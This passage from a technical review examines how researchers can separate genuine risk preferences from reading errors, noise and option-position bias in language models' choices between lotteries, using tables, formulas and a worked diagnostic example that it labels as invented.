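- "5 in 10 times" for each outcome
- the first wording, with the sure amount also written as a "100% chance"

The remaining rewrites changed the layout, added or removed instructions, or changed the tone, for example to that of a legal document or a detective story. The table shows how far, in tokens, each model's certainty equivalent moved. The row for repeated answers gives a standard deviation, and the other rows give the gap between the highest and lowest values.

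| Source of variation | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Rewording | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Added sentence | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amounts together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

Higher numbers mean more variation, so Claude Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models. One sentence in the paper calls it substantially more stable than the others, which must be a mistake, because the same paragraph describes the other models' instability as near zero.

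The near-zero wording effects in the other three models are weaker evidence of accurate reading than they appear, because the figures for rewording and added sentences exclude the 20% of versions that varied most. For rewording, that is about seven versions. Only four versions changed how the odds were stated, so the published range could miss an effect of all four.

A 50% gamble is also a weak test of whether a model misreads probabilities. A model that confused the chance of winning with the chance of losing would still get 50%, and so would one that pulled every probability towards the middle. Halving 20 takes hardly any arithmetic. Pair 2 gives a model more chances to go wrong, because it must tell 20% from 25% and multiply each by a different prize. Mikaelson and colleagues note that even odds can't show whether models weight probabilities unevenly.

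### When the prompt states the expected value

In another experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues printed each gamble's expected value in the prompt and asked each model to write out its reasoning before choosing. Each gamble had an even chance of paying half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The models chose between the gamble and each of 41 sure amounts spaced evenly between the two payoffs, again 50 times per amount. The table shows how far below the expected value each model's certainty equivalent fell.

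| Model | At $10 | At $10 million | Value of the $10 million gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Within 4% of neutral | Within 4% of neutral | $9.6–10.4 million |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Within 4% of neutral | Within 4% of neutral | $9.6–10.4 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | About 8% | $9.2 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% | $8.5 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% | $8.5 million |
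| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 10% | About 24% | $7.6 million |

Failed multiplication can't explain why the four stronger models became more cautious, because the prompt already gave the products. The models only had to compare two dollar amounts, and Kreitner and colleagues found that models do this almost perfectly. A model could still misread a long number, but dropping a zero would change the amount tenfold, and the weaker models, which stayed close to neutral, should have been at least as prone to this error.

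Being more cautious at higher stakes need not violate expected utility either. Someone with $6 million, whose utility is the logarithm of their total wealth, would value an even chance of $5 million or $15 million at about $9.2 million, and the $10 gamble at almost exactly $10. GPT-5.6 Sol gave about the same valuations.

This experiment could hardly have revealed a violation of expected utility. The $10 gamble involves only amounts from $5 to $15, and a $100 gamble only amounts from $50 to $150. If the stakes rise tenfold each time, the ranges never overlap, so one can draw a separate utility curve for each range and join the curves into a single increasing function. Any set of certainty equivalents would fit expected utility, as long as each lies between its gamble's two payoffs.

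The cause of the caution is an open question. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may reproduce people's tendency to be more careful with larger sums, or that safety training makes them more careful when more is at stake.

The effect of printing the expected value is also unclear, because the researchers printed it at every stake and have no matching results without it. In their later experiment with plain dollar gambles, Llama 4 Maverick valued an even chance of $400 or nothing at about $123, 38% below its expected value. The model may have looked neutral in the stakes experiment because the expected value was printed, but the $400 gamble also had more spread-out payoffs, and other details of the prompt may have mattered.

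### Same numbers, different settings

Another way to rule out arithmetic errors is to keep the numbers the same and change only who the choice is for. Mikaelson and colleagues gave nine models the 20-token gamble and told them to choose for themselves, for another AI or for a person. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.60 tokens when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a person. GLM-5.2's fell from 9.50 to 8.34 and Claude Opus 5's from 9.10 to 7.98. Since the multiplication was identical, something else must have caused the differences. These differences don't violate expected utility, because tokens for a person and tokens for a model are different outcomes.

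Giving the tokens a use usually increased caution too. The researchers told models that the tokens would determine a payment, extra computing power, or how strongly someone would steer a model towards helpful behaviour. Of the 20 statistically reliable shifts, 18 were towards the sure amount. GPT-5.6 did not respond to any of these changes.

The researchers then placed similar even-odds gambles in thirteen realistic scenarios, such as choosing a crop or a pension fund. Most models stayed near risk neutral, but Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of them. The researchers excluded Claude Opus 5.5 because it often refused to answer. In a scenario about its own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first, so counting only its remaining choices could have made an effect of option order look like a preference.

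Mikaelson and colleagues also searched the written explanations for calculation errors. They collected 13,538 replies in which older and newer models had chosen the option with the lower expected value, and had other models classify the reasons. Miscalculation explained at most 5% of any model's choices of this kind, except in the GLM family, where it reached 11%. Most models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these replies. The older models usually calculated it correctly but gave more weight to some detail of the scenario.

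This evidence is limited because a written explanation may not describe what produced the choice. Arithmetic with even odds is also easy, so the results are weak evidence of how often models miscalculate with less convenient probabilities.

An initial screening had also labelled 82 replies as miscalculations because their number differed from the expected one. In many of these, the model had calculated a quantity better suited to the scenario, such as a fund's value after ten years of compound growth instead of its average annual return. A program that checked only for the simple expected value would have counted these replies as errors.

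A model can also get the expected value right and make a mistake later. Claude Opus 5 replied twice about the same pair of pension funds. One fund returned 5% a year for ten years, and the other had an even chance of returning 12% or 2% a year for the whole period. Both times, the model noted that the risky fund had the higher expected value. It still chose the 5% fund in one reply. In the other, it chose the risky fund, partly because it had calculated that even a very cautious investor would find that fund as good as a certain 5.9% a year.

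That calculation used a standard utility function, u(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), with the risk-aversion parameter γ set to 10. When the function is applied to the investor's wealth after ten years (3.11 or 1.22 times the original sum), the risky fund is only as good as a guaranteed 2.8% a year. The 5.9% figure comes from applying it to a single year's growth, which ignores that a bad return would last for the whole decade. Printing the expected value would not have prevented this error.

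### Replacing a preference with a rule

The main objection to these methods is that reasoning may replace a preference with the rule "maximize expected value". Suppose a model behaves like the square-root chooser when it answers immediately, and takes the sure 3,000 in pair 1. When asked to reason, it calculates expected values of 3,000 and 3,200 and takes the gamble because its expected value is higher. Its risk aversion has disappeared, although the first answer contained no error. A preference that produced the common ratio effect could disappear in the same way.

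Models seem inclined to follow this rule. Tak and colleagues found that models that reasoned before answering maximized expected gains without being told to. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B switched between the sure amount and the gamble almost exactly where their expected values were equal. The reasoning models in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* also chose much as an expected-value maximizer would. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are more stable and more neutral because they follow the same rule.

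Models also write about risky choices mostly in terms of expected value. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes a model trained to predict people's choices between gambles. When GPT-4.1 labelled the psychological ideas in that model's reasoning, "expected value" appeared 6,495 times, while "expected utility" and "expected utility theory" appeared 29 times in total.

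However, a model may calculate an expected value and not act on it. When Tak and colleagues told models to act afraid, the models sometimes worked out that the gamble had the higher expected value, then declined it because the user wanted them to act afraid. This suggests that models default to maximizing expected value when the prompt gives no other guidance. Mikaelson and colleagues saw something similar in Llama 4 Maverick, which treated the chooser's attitude to risk as unspecified in its reasoning and then picked a default.

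One reply to the objection is that a pattern of choices that disappears under correct calculation was never a preference. This holds only if the calculation is of the quantity the chooser cares about. The square-root chooser cares about expected square roots, so a correct expected value does not show that their original choice was wrong.

Stable answers also don't show whether a departure from expected value is a mistake or a preference, because any fixed rule produces them. In scenarios where a poor result had a stated consequence, such as the seizure of a bank, Mikaelson and colleagues found that the models' choices were far from expected value but barely changed when they reworded the prompt. They suggest that the models were instead following a rule of never risking a result poor enough to trigger the consequence.

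How strongly a pattern's disappearance suggests that it was an error therefore depends on how often reasoning also removes real preferences. Suppose a pattern is equally likely to come from error or preference, and reasoning removes 95% of patterns caused by error. If it also removes 20% of real preferences, a pattern that disappears has an 83% chance of having been an error. If it removes 80%, the chance is only 54%.

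### Better controls

A researcher can supply the arithmetic without drawing attention to one decision rule. For pair 2, the prompt could list each option's expected value (750 and 800), its chance of paying nothing (75% and 80%) and its largest payoff (3,000 and 4,000), in random order and with no advice about which figure matters. If a model chose differently when the prompt gave only the expected values, that would suggest that listing them alone works as a recommendation.

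Another control is to add arithmetic of the same length about unrelated numbers, which makes the prompt equally mathematical without evaluating either lottery. If the common ratio effect disappears when the prompt gives the relevant products but not when it gives unrelated ones, the relevant products probably made the difference. They could have done so by correcting an error or by suggesting a rule.

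Unrelated text can still affect a model's answers, though. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early control that replaced a model's reasoning with rows of dots, to test whether extra text helps by allowing more hidden computation. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), filler such as dots or counting raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31.1% to 61.0%. If a pattern of choices disappeared when filler was added, the model might have used the extra computation to do the arithmetic without writing it down.

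Varying the position of the filler could reduce this problem. Filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer, so a researcher could put the same filler before or after the question and compare the model's choices. Because dots don't state a rule for choosing, a pattern that disappeared only when they came after the question would be better evidence of a calculation error than one that disappeared after written reasoning, though the model could still adopt the expected-value rule without writing it down.

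Asking a model for longer or shorter explanations is a poorer control because, as *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) points out, it changes what the model writes as well as how much.

Researchers can also choose lotteries for which the expected-value rule gives no answer. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) generates pairs with the same expected value but different spreads. It draws each lottery's lower payoff at random and then sets the higher one to produce the required average:

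higher payoff = (EV − (1 − p) × lower payoff) / p

Here p is the chance of the higher payoff. When p is 0.5 and the expected value is 1,000, one lottery might pay 200 or 1,800 and the other 700 or 1,300. The chooser with square-root utility prefers the second lottery, while the expected-value rule ranks them equally.

The same idea works for the common ratio effect. If the larger prize is 3,750 instead of 4,000, both options are worth 3,000 in pair 1 and 750 in pair 2. A model that maximizes expected value and breaks ties by choosing the safer option takes the 3,000 option both times. Neither this rule nor failed multiplication explains a model that reliably takes the sure 3,000 in pair 1 but the 3,750 lottery in pair 2, even when the prompt includes the expected values. Option order has the most influence when the options tie, so each order should appear equally often. Raising the larger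 prize slightly would then show whether safety matters to the model or only breaks ties.

Researchers can also separate calculation from choice. According to *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), models acted more rationally when a task required only expected-value reasoning than when they also had to answer a question and judge their own confidence. For lotteries, a researcher could ask the model for the products in one conversation, check them, and supply them with the lottery in another. If the products were right but the choices changed only once the model received them, the model may have had trouble combining the steps. The supplied products could still suggest a rule, as they do in any other prompt.

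Researchers could estimate how often reasoning displaces a real preference by testing a model whose preference is known, such as the Llama model that Buchanan and Foster retrained to a chosen level of risk aversion. They could let the model reason first, or give it the expected values in the prompt, and see how much of the trained risk aversion remained. If most of it disappeared, a similar disappearance in an ordinary model would be poor evidence that its risk aversion had been an error. The estimate would be rough, because a preference instilled on purpose may be more or less durable than one that arose in ordinary training.

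## Separating utility from noise and option position

A language model that reads every lottery correctly and makes no arithmetic errors may still answer erratically or favour whichever option comes first. Researchers can estimate both effects together with the model's attitude to risk by fitting one statistical model to many choices. The estimates depend on the assumed form of the errors, so the method itself needs testing.

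### A choice rule with a position term

The logit rule needs one addition to allow for option order:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[λ(EU_safe − EU_risky) + bs]))

Here λ is the precision, b is the bias toward the first option, and s is 1 when the safer option comes first and −1 when it comes second. A separate term can capture the effect of labels, provided the same label doesn't always come first.

The table shows how many times in 100 a risk-neutral model with λ = 0.5 and b = 1 takes a sure amount instead of a 50% chance of 20 tokens.

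| Sure amount | Sure amount first | Sure amount second | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27 | 5 | 16 |
| 8 | 50 | 12 | 31 |
| 10 | 73 | 27 | 50 |
| 12 | 88 | 50 | 69 |
| 14 | 95 | 73 | 84 |

If the researcher always lists the sure amount first and leaves out the position term, the fitted curve crosses 50% at 8 tokens, which is the certainty equivalent for a risk-averse chooser with the utility function u(x) = x^0.76. If the sure amount always comes second, the curve crosses at 12 tokens and the same model looks risk seeking, with an exponent of 1.36.

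Adding the position term afterwards would not correct the estimate from either dataset. When the sure amount always comes first, the bracket in the formula is 0.5(x − 10) + 1 = 0.5(x − 8). A risk-neutral model that favours the first option would therefore give the same answers as a risk-averse model that is unaffected by position, so the researcher has to vary the order. Using each order equally often brings the estimate back to 10 tokens even without a position term, but the fitted precision drops from 0.5 to about 0.41 because the fit treats the position effect as randomness. Including the term recovers both numbers.

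### Why a one-token answer follows the logit rule

Economists who study people have to assume that choices follow the logit rule. Buchanan and Foster show that it holds exactly when a language model must answer with a single token. The model gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(u_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(u_j/τ)

Here u_i is the score of token i, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Dividing the probability of A by that of B cancels the sum and leaves odds of e^((u_A − u_B)/τ), which is the logit rule. With an open model, researchers can read the scores directly instead of inferring them from repeated choices.

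This result would also hold for a model that scored options only by their position, so it doesn't show that the scores measure utility. Buchanan and Foster tested seven open and five commercial models to see whether the gap between two scores behaves like a difference in utility.

Each portfolio was described by its expected return, from 2% to 18%, and its standard deviation, from 10% to 55%. Each pair appeared twice, once in each order. Suppose the first-listed option leads by 3 points in one order and trails by 1 in the other. The difference between the portfolios then accounts for (3 + 1)/2 = 2 points, and being listed first adds (3 − 1)/2 = 1 point.

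With position effects removed this way, every model favoured the better portfolio in all the dominance tests. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, were rare. Eleven models ranked at least 95% of the tested triples consistently, and Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked 86%.

The models did worse when the menu included a third portfolio that was inferior to both of the others. Adding this portfolio should not affect the odds between the original two, a requirement economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Gemma 4's average score on this test corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in those odds. Llama 3.1 8B performed best, with a score that corresponds to a change of about 17%.

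### Position effects in close choices

Buchanan and Foster write that position bias has no economic consequence because models show it only when the portfolios are identical. Their appendix contradicts this. For the seven open models, they counted how often a model picked the same position after the portfolios swapped places, which means position decided the choice.

| Type of pair | Choices decided by position |
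|---|---|
| One portfolio dominates | 0% |
| Higher return against lower risk | 14% |
| Equal utility according to the fitted model | 42% |

The middle row matters most because it covers trade-offs between return and risk, the choices that reveal a risk attitude. The letter A itself probably wasn't responsible, since random labels made no meaningful difference.

The size of the bias also varied from pair to pair. Qwen3-8B favoured the first position on average in the main set of menus and the second in randomly drawn ones. A single value of b can't describe that variation. Showing each pair in both orders removes the bias from each pair, as long as the bias is equally strong when the portfolios swap positions.

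Buchanan and Foster had four models explain their choice before giving it, and this did not remove the position bias in any of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the position term rose from 0.17 to 2.63, partly because the model's score gaps grew overall. After dividing by the fitted scale to correct for this, being listed first was worth roughly 4.5 percentage points of expected return without an explanation and 14 with one.

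### The estimates of risk aversion

To measure risk aversion, Buchanan and Foster assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ has the value

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²).

This is the expected utility of a chooser with u(x) = x − βx², and a positive β means risk aversion. The estimates of β were positive for all twelve models and ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. Given a choice between a portfolio that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 40% and one that returns 6% with a standard deviation of 20%, a chooser takes the first only if β is below about 0.0046, so the least and most risk-averse models would choose differently.

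Some of these attitudes depended on how the prompt was presented. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three versions of the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B's β was 0.0091 in the standard version but 0.0002, close to risk neutrality, when the same numbers appeared in a compact layout. A preference should stay the same when only the layout changes. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) also found that seemingly unimportant changes to questions without a clearly best answer could radically shift models' choices.

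The main estimates also cover only one-token answers, given without deliberation, in a single investment setting. The quadratic utility function implies that returns above 1/(2β) make the chooser worse off. For Ministral 3 8B, that threshold is about 44%, which the riskiest portfolios would often exceed, so β is at best a rough summary. The prompts also gave averages and standard deviations instead of payoffs and probabilities, so the experiment could not reveal a common ratio effect.

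### Training in a known preference

An ordinary model's true risk attitude is unknown, so an estimate of it can't be checked. Buchanan and Foster therefore built a positive control, a case where the right answer is known in advance. They retrained Llama 3.1 8B to make the score gap for each pair of portfolios match κ(V_A − V_B), where κ sets the scale and V uses a β they chose. Training mainly penalized the squared difference between the gap and this target. They then estimated β from portfolio pairs the model had not seen in training.

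| Target β | Recovered β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

Buchanan and Foster say that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but each target is more than three of their own standard errors from the estimate, which puts it outside the interval. The differences are small in practice, about 13% and 1% of the targets.

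Every method for separating errors from preferences needs a control like this, because Armstrong and Mindermann's proof means that choices alone can't confirm a method's classifications. A method that classified every departure from expected value as an error would be right about any model whose departures were all errors. Its flaw would show only when it was tested on a model with a known preference. Detecting the opposite mistake, classifying errors as preferences, requires a second control, such as a model trained to treat 20% as 25%.

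This control was easy because the trained utility had the same form that the estimator assumed, and the prompt was the same. Training also penalized position bias, so the finished models had almost none. An earlier version without that penalty chose the first option 57% of the time, and its estimate was still 0.0001. That is encouraging, but many ordinary models have a much stronger bias.

A control for expected-utility violations would have to be harder. Researchers could train one model to weight probabilities as prospect theory describes, and another to have square-root utility but misread certain percentages. If comprehension checks, changes of notation and riskless copies could not distinguish these two models, researchers could not rely on them to separate mistakes from preferences in ordinary models.

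### True-and-error models

Psychologists and economists also use repeated questions to separate unstable answers from stable patterns. A true-and-error model assumes that a chooser has a true answer to each question and sometimes gives the other one by mistake. Write S for the safer option and R for the riskier one, so that SR across the two pairs is the common ratio effect. If the error rates in the two pairs are e₁ and e₂, the probability of seeing SR in two separate rounds is

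p_SS[(1 − e₁)e₂]² + p_SR[(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)]² + p_RS[e₁e₂]² + p_RR[e₁(1 − e₂)]²,

where p_SS is the probability that the true pattern is SS, and so on. The error rates come from how often people change their answers. Someone with a fixed true answer and an error rate of e gives different answers in two rounds with probability 2e(1 − e).

The noisy square-root chooser has a true pattern of SS, but with error rates of about 11% and 37%, it shows SR in 33% of single rounds. It shows SR in both of two rounds only 11% of the time. If a third of a group truly preferred SR and nobody made mistakes, 33% would show SR in one round and the same 33% would show it in both, so it takes a second round to distinguish the two cases.

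The method requires independent errors, a condition that fresh conversations with a language model largely meet, since each uses the same prompt and a new random draw. But the method also relies on a true pattern that lasts through a round and may differ between rounds, and fresh conversations have no shared state that could preserve such a pattern. The chance of seeing SR twice is therefore always the square of the chance of seeing it once. A single true pattern made up of the majority answers fits these data perfectly, with every minority answer counted as an error.

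For fresh conversations, a true-and-error analysis therefore amounts to a majority vote. Repetition can average out random errors, so the analysis would correctly find no true violation by the noisy square-root chooser. But repetition can't average out an error that recurs in every conversation, such as a habit of favouring the first option. When that habit lowers the safer option's share in pair 2 to 38%, as in the earlier example, the analysis would wrongly report a true violation.

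If all the questions share one conversation, the model can see its earlier answers and may simply repeat them. A compromise would be to have the model write down how it will approach risky choices, then ask each question in a separate copy of that conversation. The written approach could differ from round to round, while the errors within a round would stay independent.

Variation among repeated samples from a model doesn't show how much models, or people, differ from one another. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* ran each model as 30 simulated participants and attributes the differences among them to the choice and order of stimuli and to random sampling.

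### Transitivity tests on Llama models

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, repeatedly sampled choices from ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. They used five sets of five gambles from experiments on people. Gambles with a higher chance of winning generally had smaller prizes. They wrote the probabilities and money in six formats and used both option orders and ten random seeds, which gave 60,000 one-token choices in total.

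They tested two definitions of transitivity for a chooser whose answers vary. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if the chooser picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they also pick A over C at least half the time. The mixture model treats each answer as a random draw from several rankings, none of which contains a cycle. This requires

P_AB + P_BC − P_AC ≤ 1.

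Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 would pass the first test but fail the second, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 is 1.2.

Song and colleagues compared each definition of transitivity with a model that allowed any choice probabilities, using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another. Of 600 comparisons, only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity. All 11 involved versions trained for chat or to follow instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred in the format that combined percentages with dollar signs, although the gambles were the same in every format.

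The low failure rate is weaker evidence of stable preferences than it seems, because the analysis pooled the two option orders. A language model that always picked "Gamble 1" would choose each gamble in exactly half of its comparisons. These shares satisfy the mixture model, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is only 0.5. Only 5% of all possible sets of choice probabilities satisfy the mixture model, so always picking "Gamble 1" would produce a Bayes factor of nearly 20 in favour of transitivity. Random answers would have a similar effect. Choices by the base versions, which had no chat or instruction training, consistently supported the mixture model, but it is unclear how much of that support came from position or chance.

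The samples were not fully independent either. Song and colleagues list ten seeds, but one appears twice, so one run may have duplicated another. They also reset the seed before every question, which can give different questions the same random draw. A draw that happened to favour "Gamble 1" would then favour it on all of those questions, making errors correlated across them.

### Several rankings in one model

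A cycle could also arise because a model switches between rankings that are each consistent. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, varying the order, labels and wording. If each item had one fixed score plus independent noise, a model that usually chose A over B and B over C would choose A over C at least as often as it made either of those choices. The models broke this rule much more often than sampling error would explain, and a mixture of rankings often predicted their choices better than one fixed score per item.

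However, extra rankings may reflect errors rather than extra preferences. Cities have a correct ranking by population, so when two rankings conflict, at least one must be wrong. Describing OLMo 3 7B's answers took the equivalent of 4.9 rankings for cities and 2.4 for moral dilemmas. The 4.9 figure is less certain, because in Chawla and colleagues' tests on simulated data, their method worked well with up to four rankings but less well with five.

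A model could break the same rule because it has several rankings, or because it has one ranking but gives noisier answers to pairs that are harder to compare.

### Noise that grows with complexity

Enke and Shubatt (2023), in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, measured how hard it is for people to compare different lotteries. They paid 1,148 people for identifying the lottery with the highest expected value in 2,220 problems. This task has a right answer whatever a person's attitude to risk, and people got it wrong 27% of the time on average. Their complexity index predicts this error rate from features of the lotteries, such as the number of outcomes, the size of the payoffs and the presence of losses.

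The most important feature is excess dissimilarity, which is the area between the two lotteries' cumulative probability curves minus the difference in their expected values. An 80% chance of $20 and a 70% chance of $21 have an excess dissimilarity of 1.4. Replacing the second lottery with a 21% chance of $70 leaves that lottery's expected value unchanged but raises the excess dissimilarity to 21, because the first lottery's better odds must now be weighed against a much larger prize.

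By this measure, pair 1 scores 1,200 and pair 2 scores 300. The earlier noise calculation assumed that errors were equally large in both pairs, so the safer option's share fell from 89% to 63%. If errors in pair 2 were also a quarter as large as in pair 1, the share would stay at 89%. How much of the common ratio effect noise can explain therefore depends on how noise varies between lotteries.

Enke and Shubatt then applied the index to about a million choices between lotteries. The share of people choosing the option with the higher expected value was 39 percentage points lower in the most complex problems than in the simplest. This noise can be mistaken for a risk preference. It lowers the share choosing a lottery worth more than the sure alternative toward 50%, which makes people look risk averse, and raises the share choosing a lottery worth less, which makes them look risk seeking.

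| Problems used | Fitted exponent of u(x) = x^r | Implied value of a 50% chance of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery worth more than the sure amount | 0.77 | 8.1 |
| Lottery worth less than the sure amount | 1.04 | 10.3 |

Most experiments that offer a lottery or a sure amount use lotteries worth at least as much as the sure amount, so they probably overstate people's risk aversion. Including both kinds of problem in equal numbers would help, as would letting precision depend on complexity:

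λ = λ₀ + λ₁/complexity

With this change, a model that assumed everyone maximizes expected value explained 60% of the variation in choice rates, slightly more than the 58% for full prospect theory with constant noise. Prospect theory with complexity-dependent noise explained 69%, so prospect theory captured some variation that noise did not.

The index assumes that features that make expected values hard to compare also make a person's preferences hard to work out. This has moderate support from a separate experiment, in which the index had a correlation of 0.49 with people's uncertainty about their choices. The index is also based on human mistakes, and a language model may have more trouble with fractions or long numbers than with dissimilar lotteries. A researcher could build an equivalent index for a model by asking it in fresh conversations which lottery has the higher expected value,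 then using its error rates to set the precision for each problem.

### When prospect theory fits best

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* fitted five accounts of choice to nine models' decisions between 50:50 gambles and sure amounts. Versions of prospect theory fitted best for eight of the models, even after a penalty for extra parameters. Estimates of loss aversion ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, where 1 means equal weight for gains and losses. A standard estimate for people is 2.25, so the fitted values don't support the idea that the models share people's risk preferences. Every gamble had even odds, so the fits could not measure probability weighting.

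Prospect theory fit GPT-4o mini's choices better than the alternatives did, but still poorly, improving only modestly on a baseline that ignored the amounts on offer. The best fit also changed with the prompt layout. GPT-5 Nano's choices favoured prospect theory when each gamble appeared in its own prompt, but risk neutrality when all the gambles appeared together.

The study's second experiment shows how prospect theory can fit choices almost perfectly without any such preference. GPT-5 Nano and Kimi K2.5 decided whether to buy a stock that was equally likely to rise or fall by stated percentages. In most conditions, they bought when the expected value was positive and declined when it was zero or negative. A risk-neutral logit model predicts a 50% chance of buying when the expected value is zero, so it can't reproduce the models' consistent refusals in these ties, which made up about 14%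 of the decisions.

Prospect theory can reproduce them with a very small amount of loss aversion. Suppose losses count 1.01 times as much as gains. A stock that may rise or fall by 5% is then worth

0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1.01 × 5 = −0.025.

With a precision of 200, the logit rule gives the model less than a 1% chance of buying it. If the possible gain is 6% instead, the value is +0.475 and the model buys almost every time. The fitted theory matches every choice, but so does the rule "maximize expected value and decline ties". The study therefore avoids interpreting loss aversion when choices are almost perfectly predictable.

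Researchers could check such fits by simulating an expected-value maximizer that declines ties, giving it the same gambles, and fitting the same five accounts to its choices. If prospect theory also fits those choices best, then its fitting a language model's choices best is not evidence of a prospect-theory preference. Further simulations could add a position habit or complexity-dependent noise to show which errors can look like attitudes to risk in the fitted results.

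## Diagnosing one apparent violation, and what can remain when errors are removed

Suppose a language model takes the sure 3,000 in 85 of 100 runs of pair 1, but the 25% chance of 3,000 in only 30 of 100 runs of pair 2. No utility function makes the 3,000 option better in one pair and worse in the other, so this looks like a common ratio effect. The majority choice reversed in the same way when Kahneman and Tversky offered people these pairs. All the results for this model are invented to show how a researcher could test for possible errors one at a time.

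### The constructed results

The standard error of a share p from n independent runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 runs, that is 3.6 percentage points for a share of 85% and 4.6 for 30%. The table gives the share of runs in which the model took the 3,000 option, based on 100 runs in every row except the comprehension row. The 95% intervals use Wilson's method, which is more accurate than the simple formula near 0% and 100%.

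| Condition | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, riskier option first | 85% (77–91) | 30% (22–40) |
| Order and labels balanced | 86% (78–91) | 36% (27–46) |
| Second balanced batch | 84% (76–90) | 33% (25–43) |
| Decimals | 87% (79–92) | 31% (23–41) |
| Counts out of 100 | 83% (74–89) | 37% (28–47) |
| Fractions | 86% (78–91) | 52% (42–62) |
| Second batch, comprehension answers all correct | 85% (76–90) | 33% (24–43) |
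| Lotteries described as boxes | 84% (76–90) | 36% (27–46) |
| Riskless copies of the boxes | 12% (7–20) | 15% (9–23) |
| Several figures supplied | 80% (71–87) | 37% (28–47) |
| Expected values alone supplied | 41% (32–51) | 22% (15–31) |

The intervals are valid only if each run is an independent random draw. At temperature zero, 100 runs of one prompt are little more than one run repeated, so the formula would greatly overstate the evidence.

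### Working through the errors

*Position and labels.* The original prompt always listed the riskier option first. With order and labels balanced, the model takes the safer option in pair 2 in 22 of 50 runs when that option is listed first and 14 of 50 when it is listed second. The gap is 16 points with a margin of error of about 19, so the test is too small to establish a position effect. The results can still show that position isn't the whole explanation. If a habit adds a fixed amount to the utility of whichever option comes first, the safer option's share across both orders exceeds 50% only when that option has the higher utility, so the habit alone can't produce 86% in one pair and 36% in the other.

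The second batch repeats the test and agrees well with the first, since two batches with the same true share could easily differ by 10 points in pair 1 and 13 in pair 2. This makes chance a less likely explanation. It also makes symmetric noise around an expected utility function less likely, because such noise can't reverse the majority choice. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove this for several models of noise in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*.

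The reversal appears with percentages, decimals and counts, so a misreading tied to one notation is a less likely cause. A tendency to overestimate small probabilities in every notation could still explain it. With fractions, the safer option's share in pair 2 is 17.5 points higher than in the two balanced percentage batches combined, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Fractions, percentages or both must therefore be causing errors.

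To check comprehension, the researcher copies each conversation after the choice and asks the comprehension questions in the copy. For pair 2, the model answered all of them correctly in 91 of 100 runs with percentages but only 70 with fractions, which is a reason to trust the percentage results more. It took the safer option in 30 of those 91 runs. Even if it had also done so in the other nine, the total would have been 39 of 100, still a minority. The misunderstandings that the questions detected therefore can't explain the reversal, though the model may have read a number correctly when asked about it and wrongly when choosing.

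*Riskless copies.* The 3,000 option pays less in both copies, so choosing it is a mistake. The model does so in 12% and 15% of runs, with no sign of a common ratio effect, and in 96% of runs it says that the payment is fixed. If risk itself doesn't make errors more common, such errors are far too rare to explain the lottery choices. A chooser who really preferred the 3,000 option in both pairs would have to err in 64% of the pair 2 box lotteries, and one who really preferred the 4,000 option in both would have to err in 84% of the pair 1 box lotteries.

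When the prompt lists each option's expected value, chance of paying nothing and largest payoff, the reversal remains, so multiplication errors are unlikely to be the cause. When the prompt lists only the expected values, the safer option's share in pair 1 drops by another 39 points and the reversal disappears. A researcher who had tried only that version would probably have blamed bad arithmetic. The two results suggest that the model treated the expected values as a recommendation when they were listed alone.

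Other results would have led to other diagnoses:

| Pattern of results | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Reversal disappears when order and labels are balanced | Position or label habit |
| Safer share drops in pair 2 but stays above 50% | Undecidable without a noise model: random choice or a weak preference |
| Reversal appears in one notation, which the model often misreads | Reading error |
| Reversal appears only in runs with wrong comprehension answers | Reading or calculation error, or a rough way of choosing that also fails the questions |
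| Riskless copies show the same reversal, and the model says the payment is fixed | Valuation error common to both tasks |
| Riskless copies show the same reversal, and the model says the payment could vary | Undecidable: it may have taken the copies for lotteries |
| Reversal disappears when several figures are supplied | Probably a calculation error |
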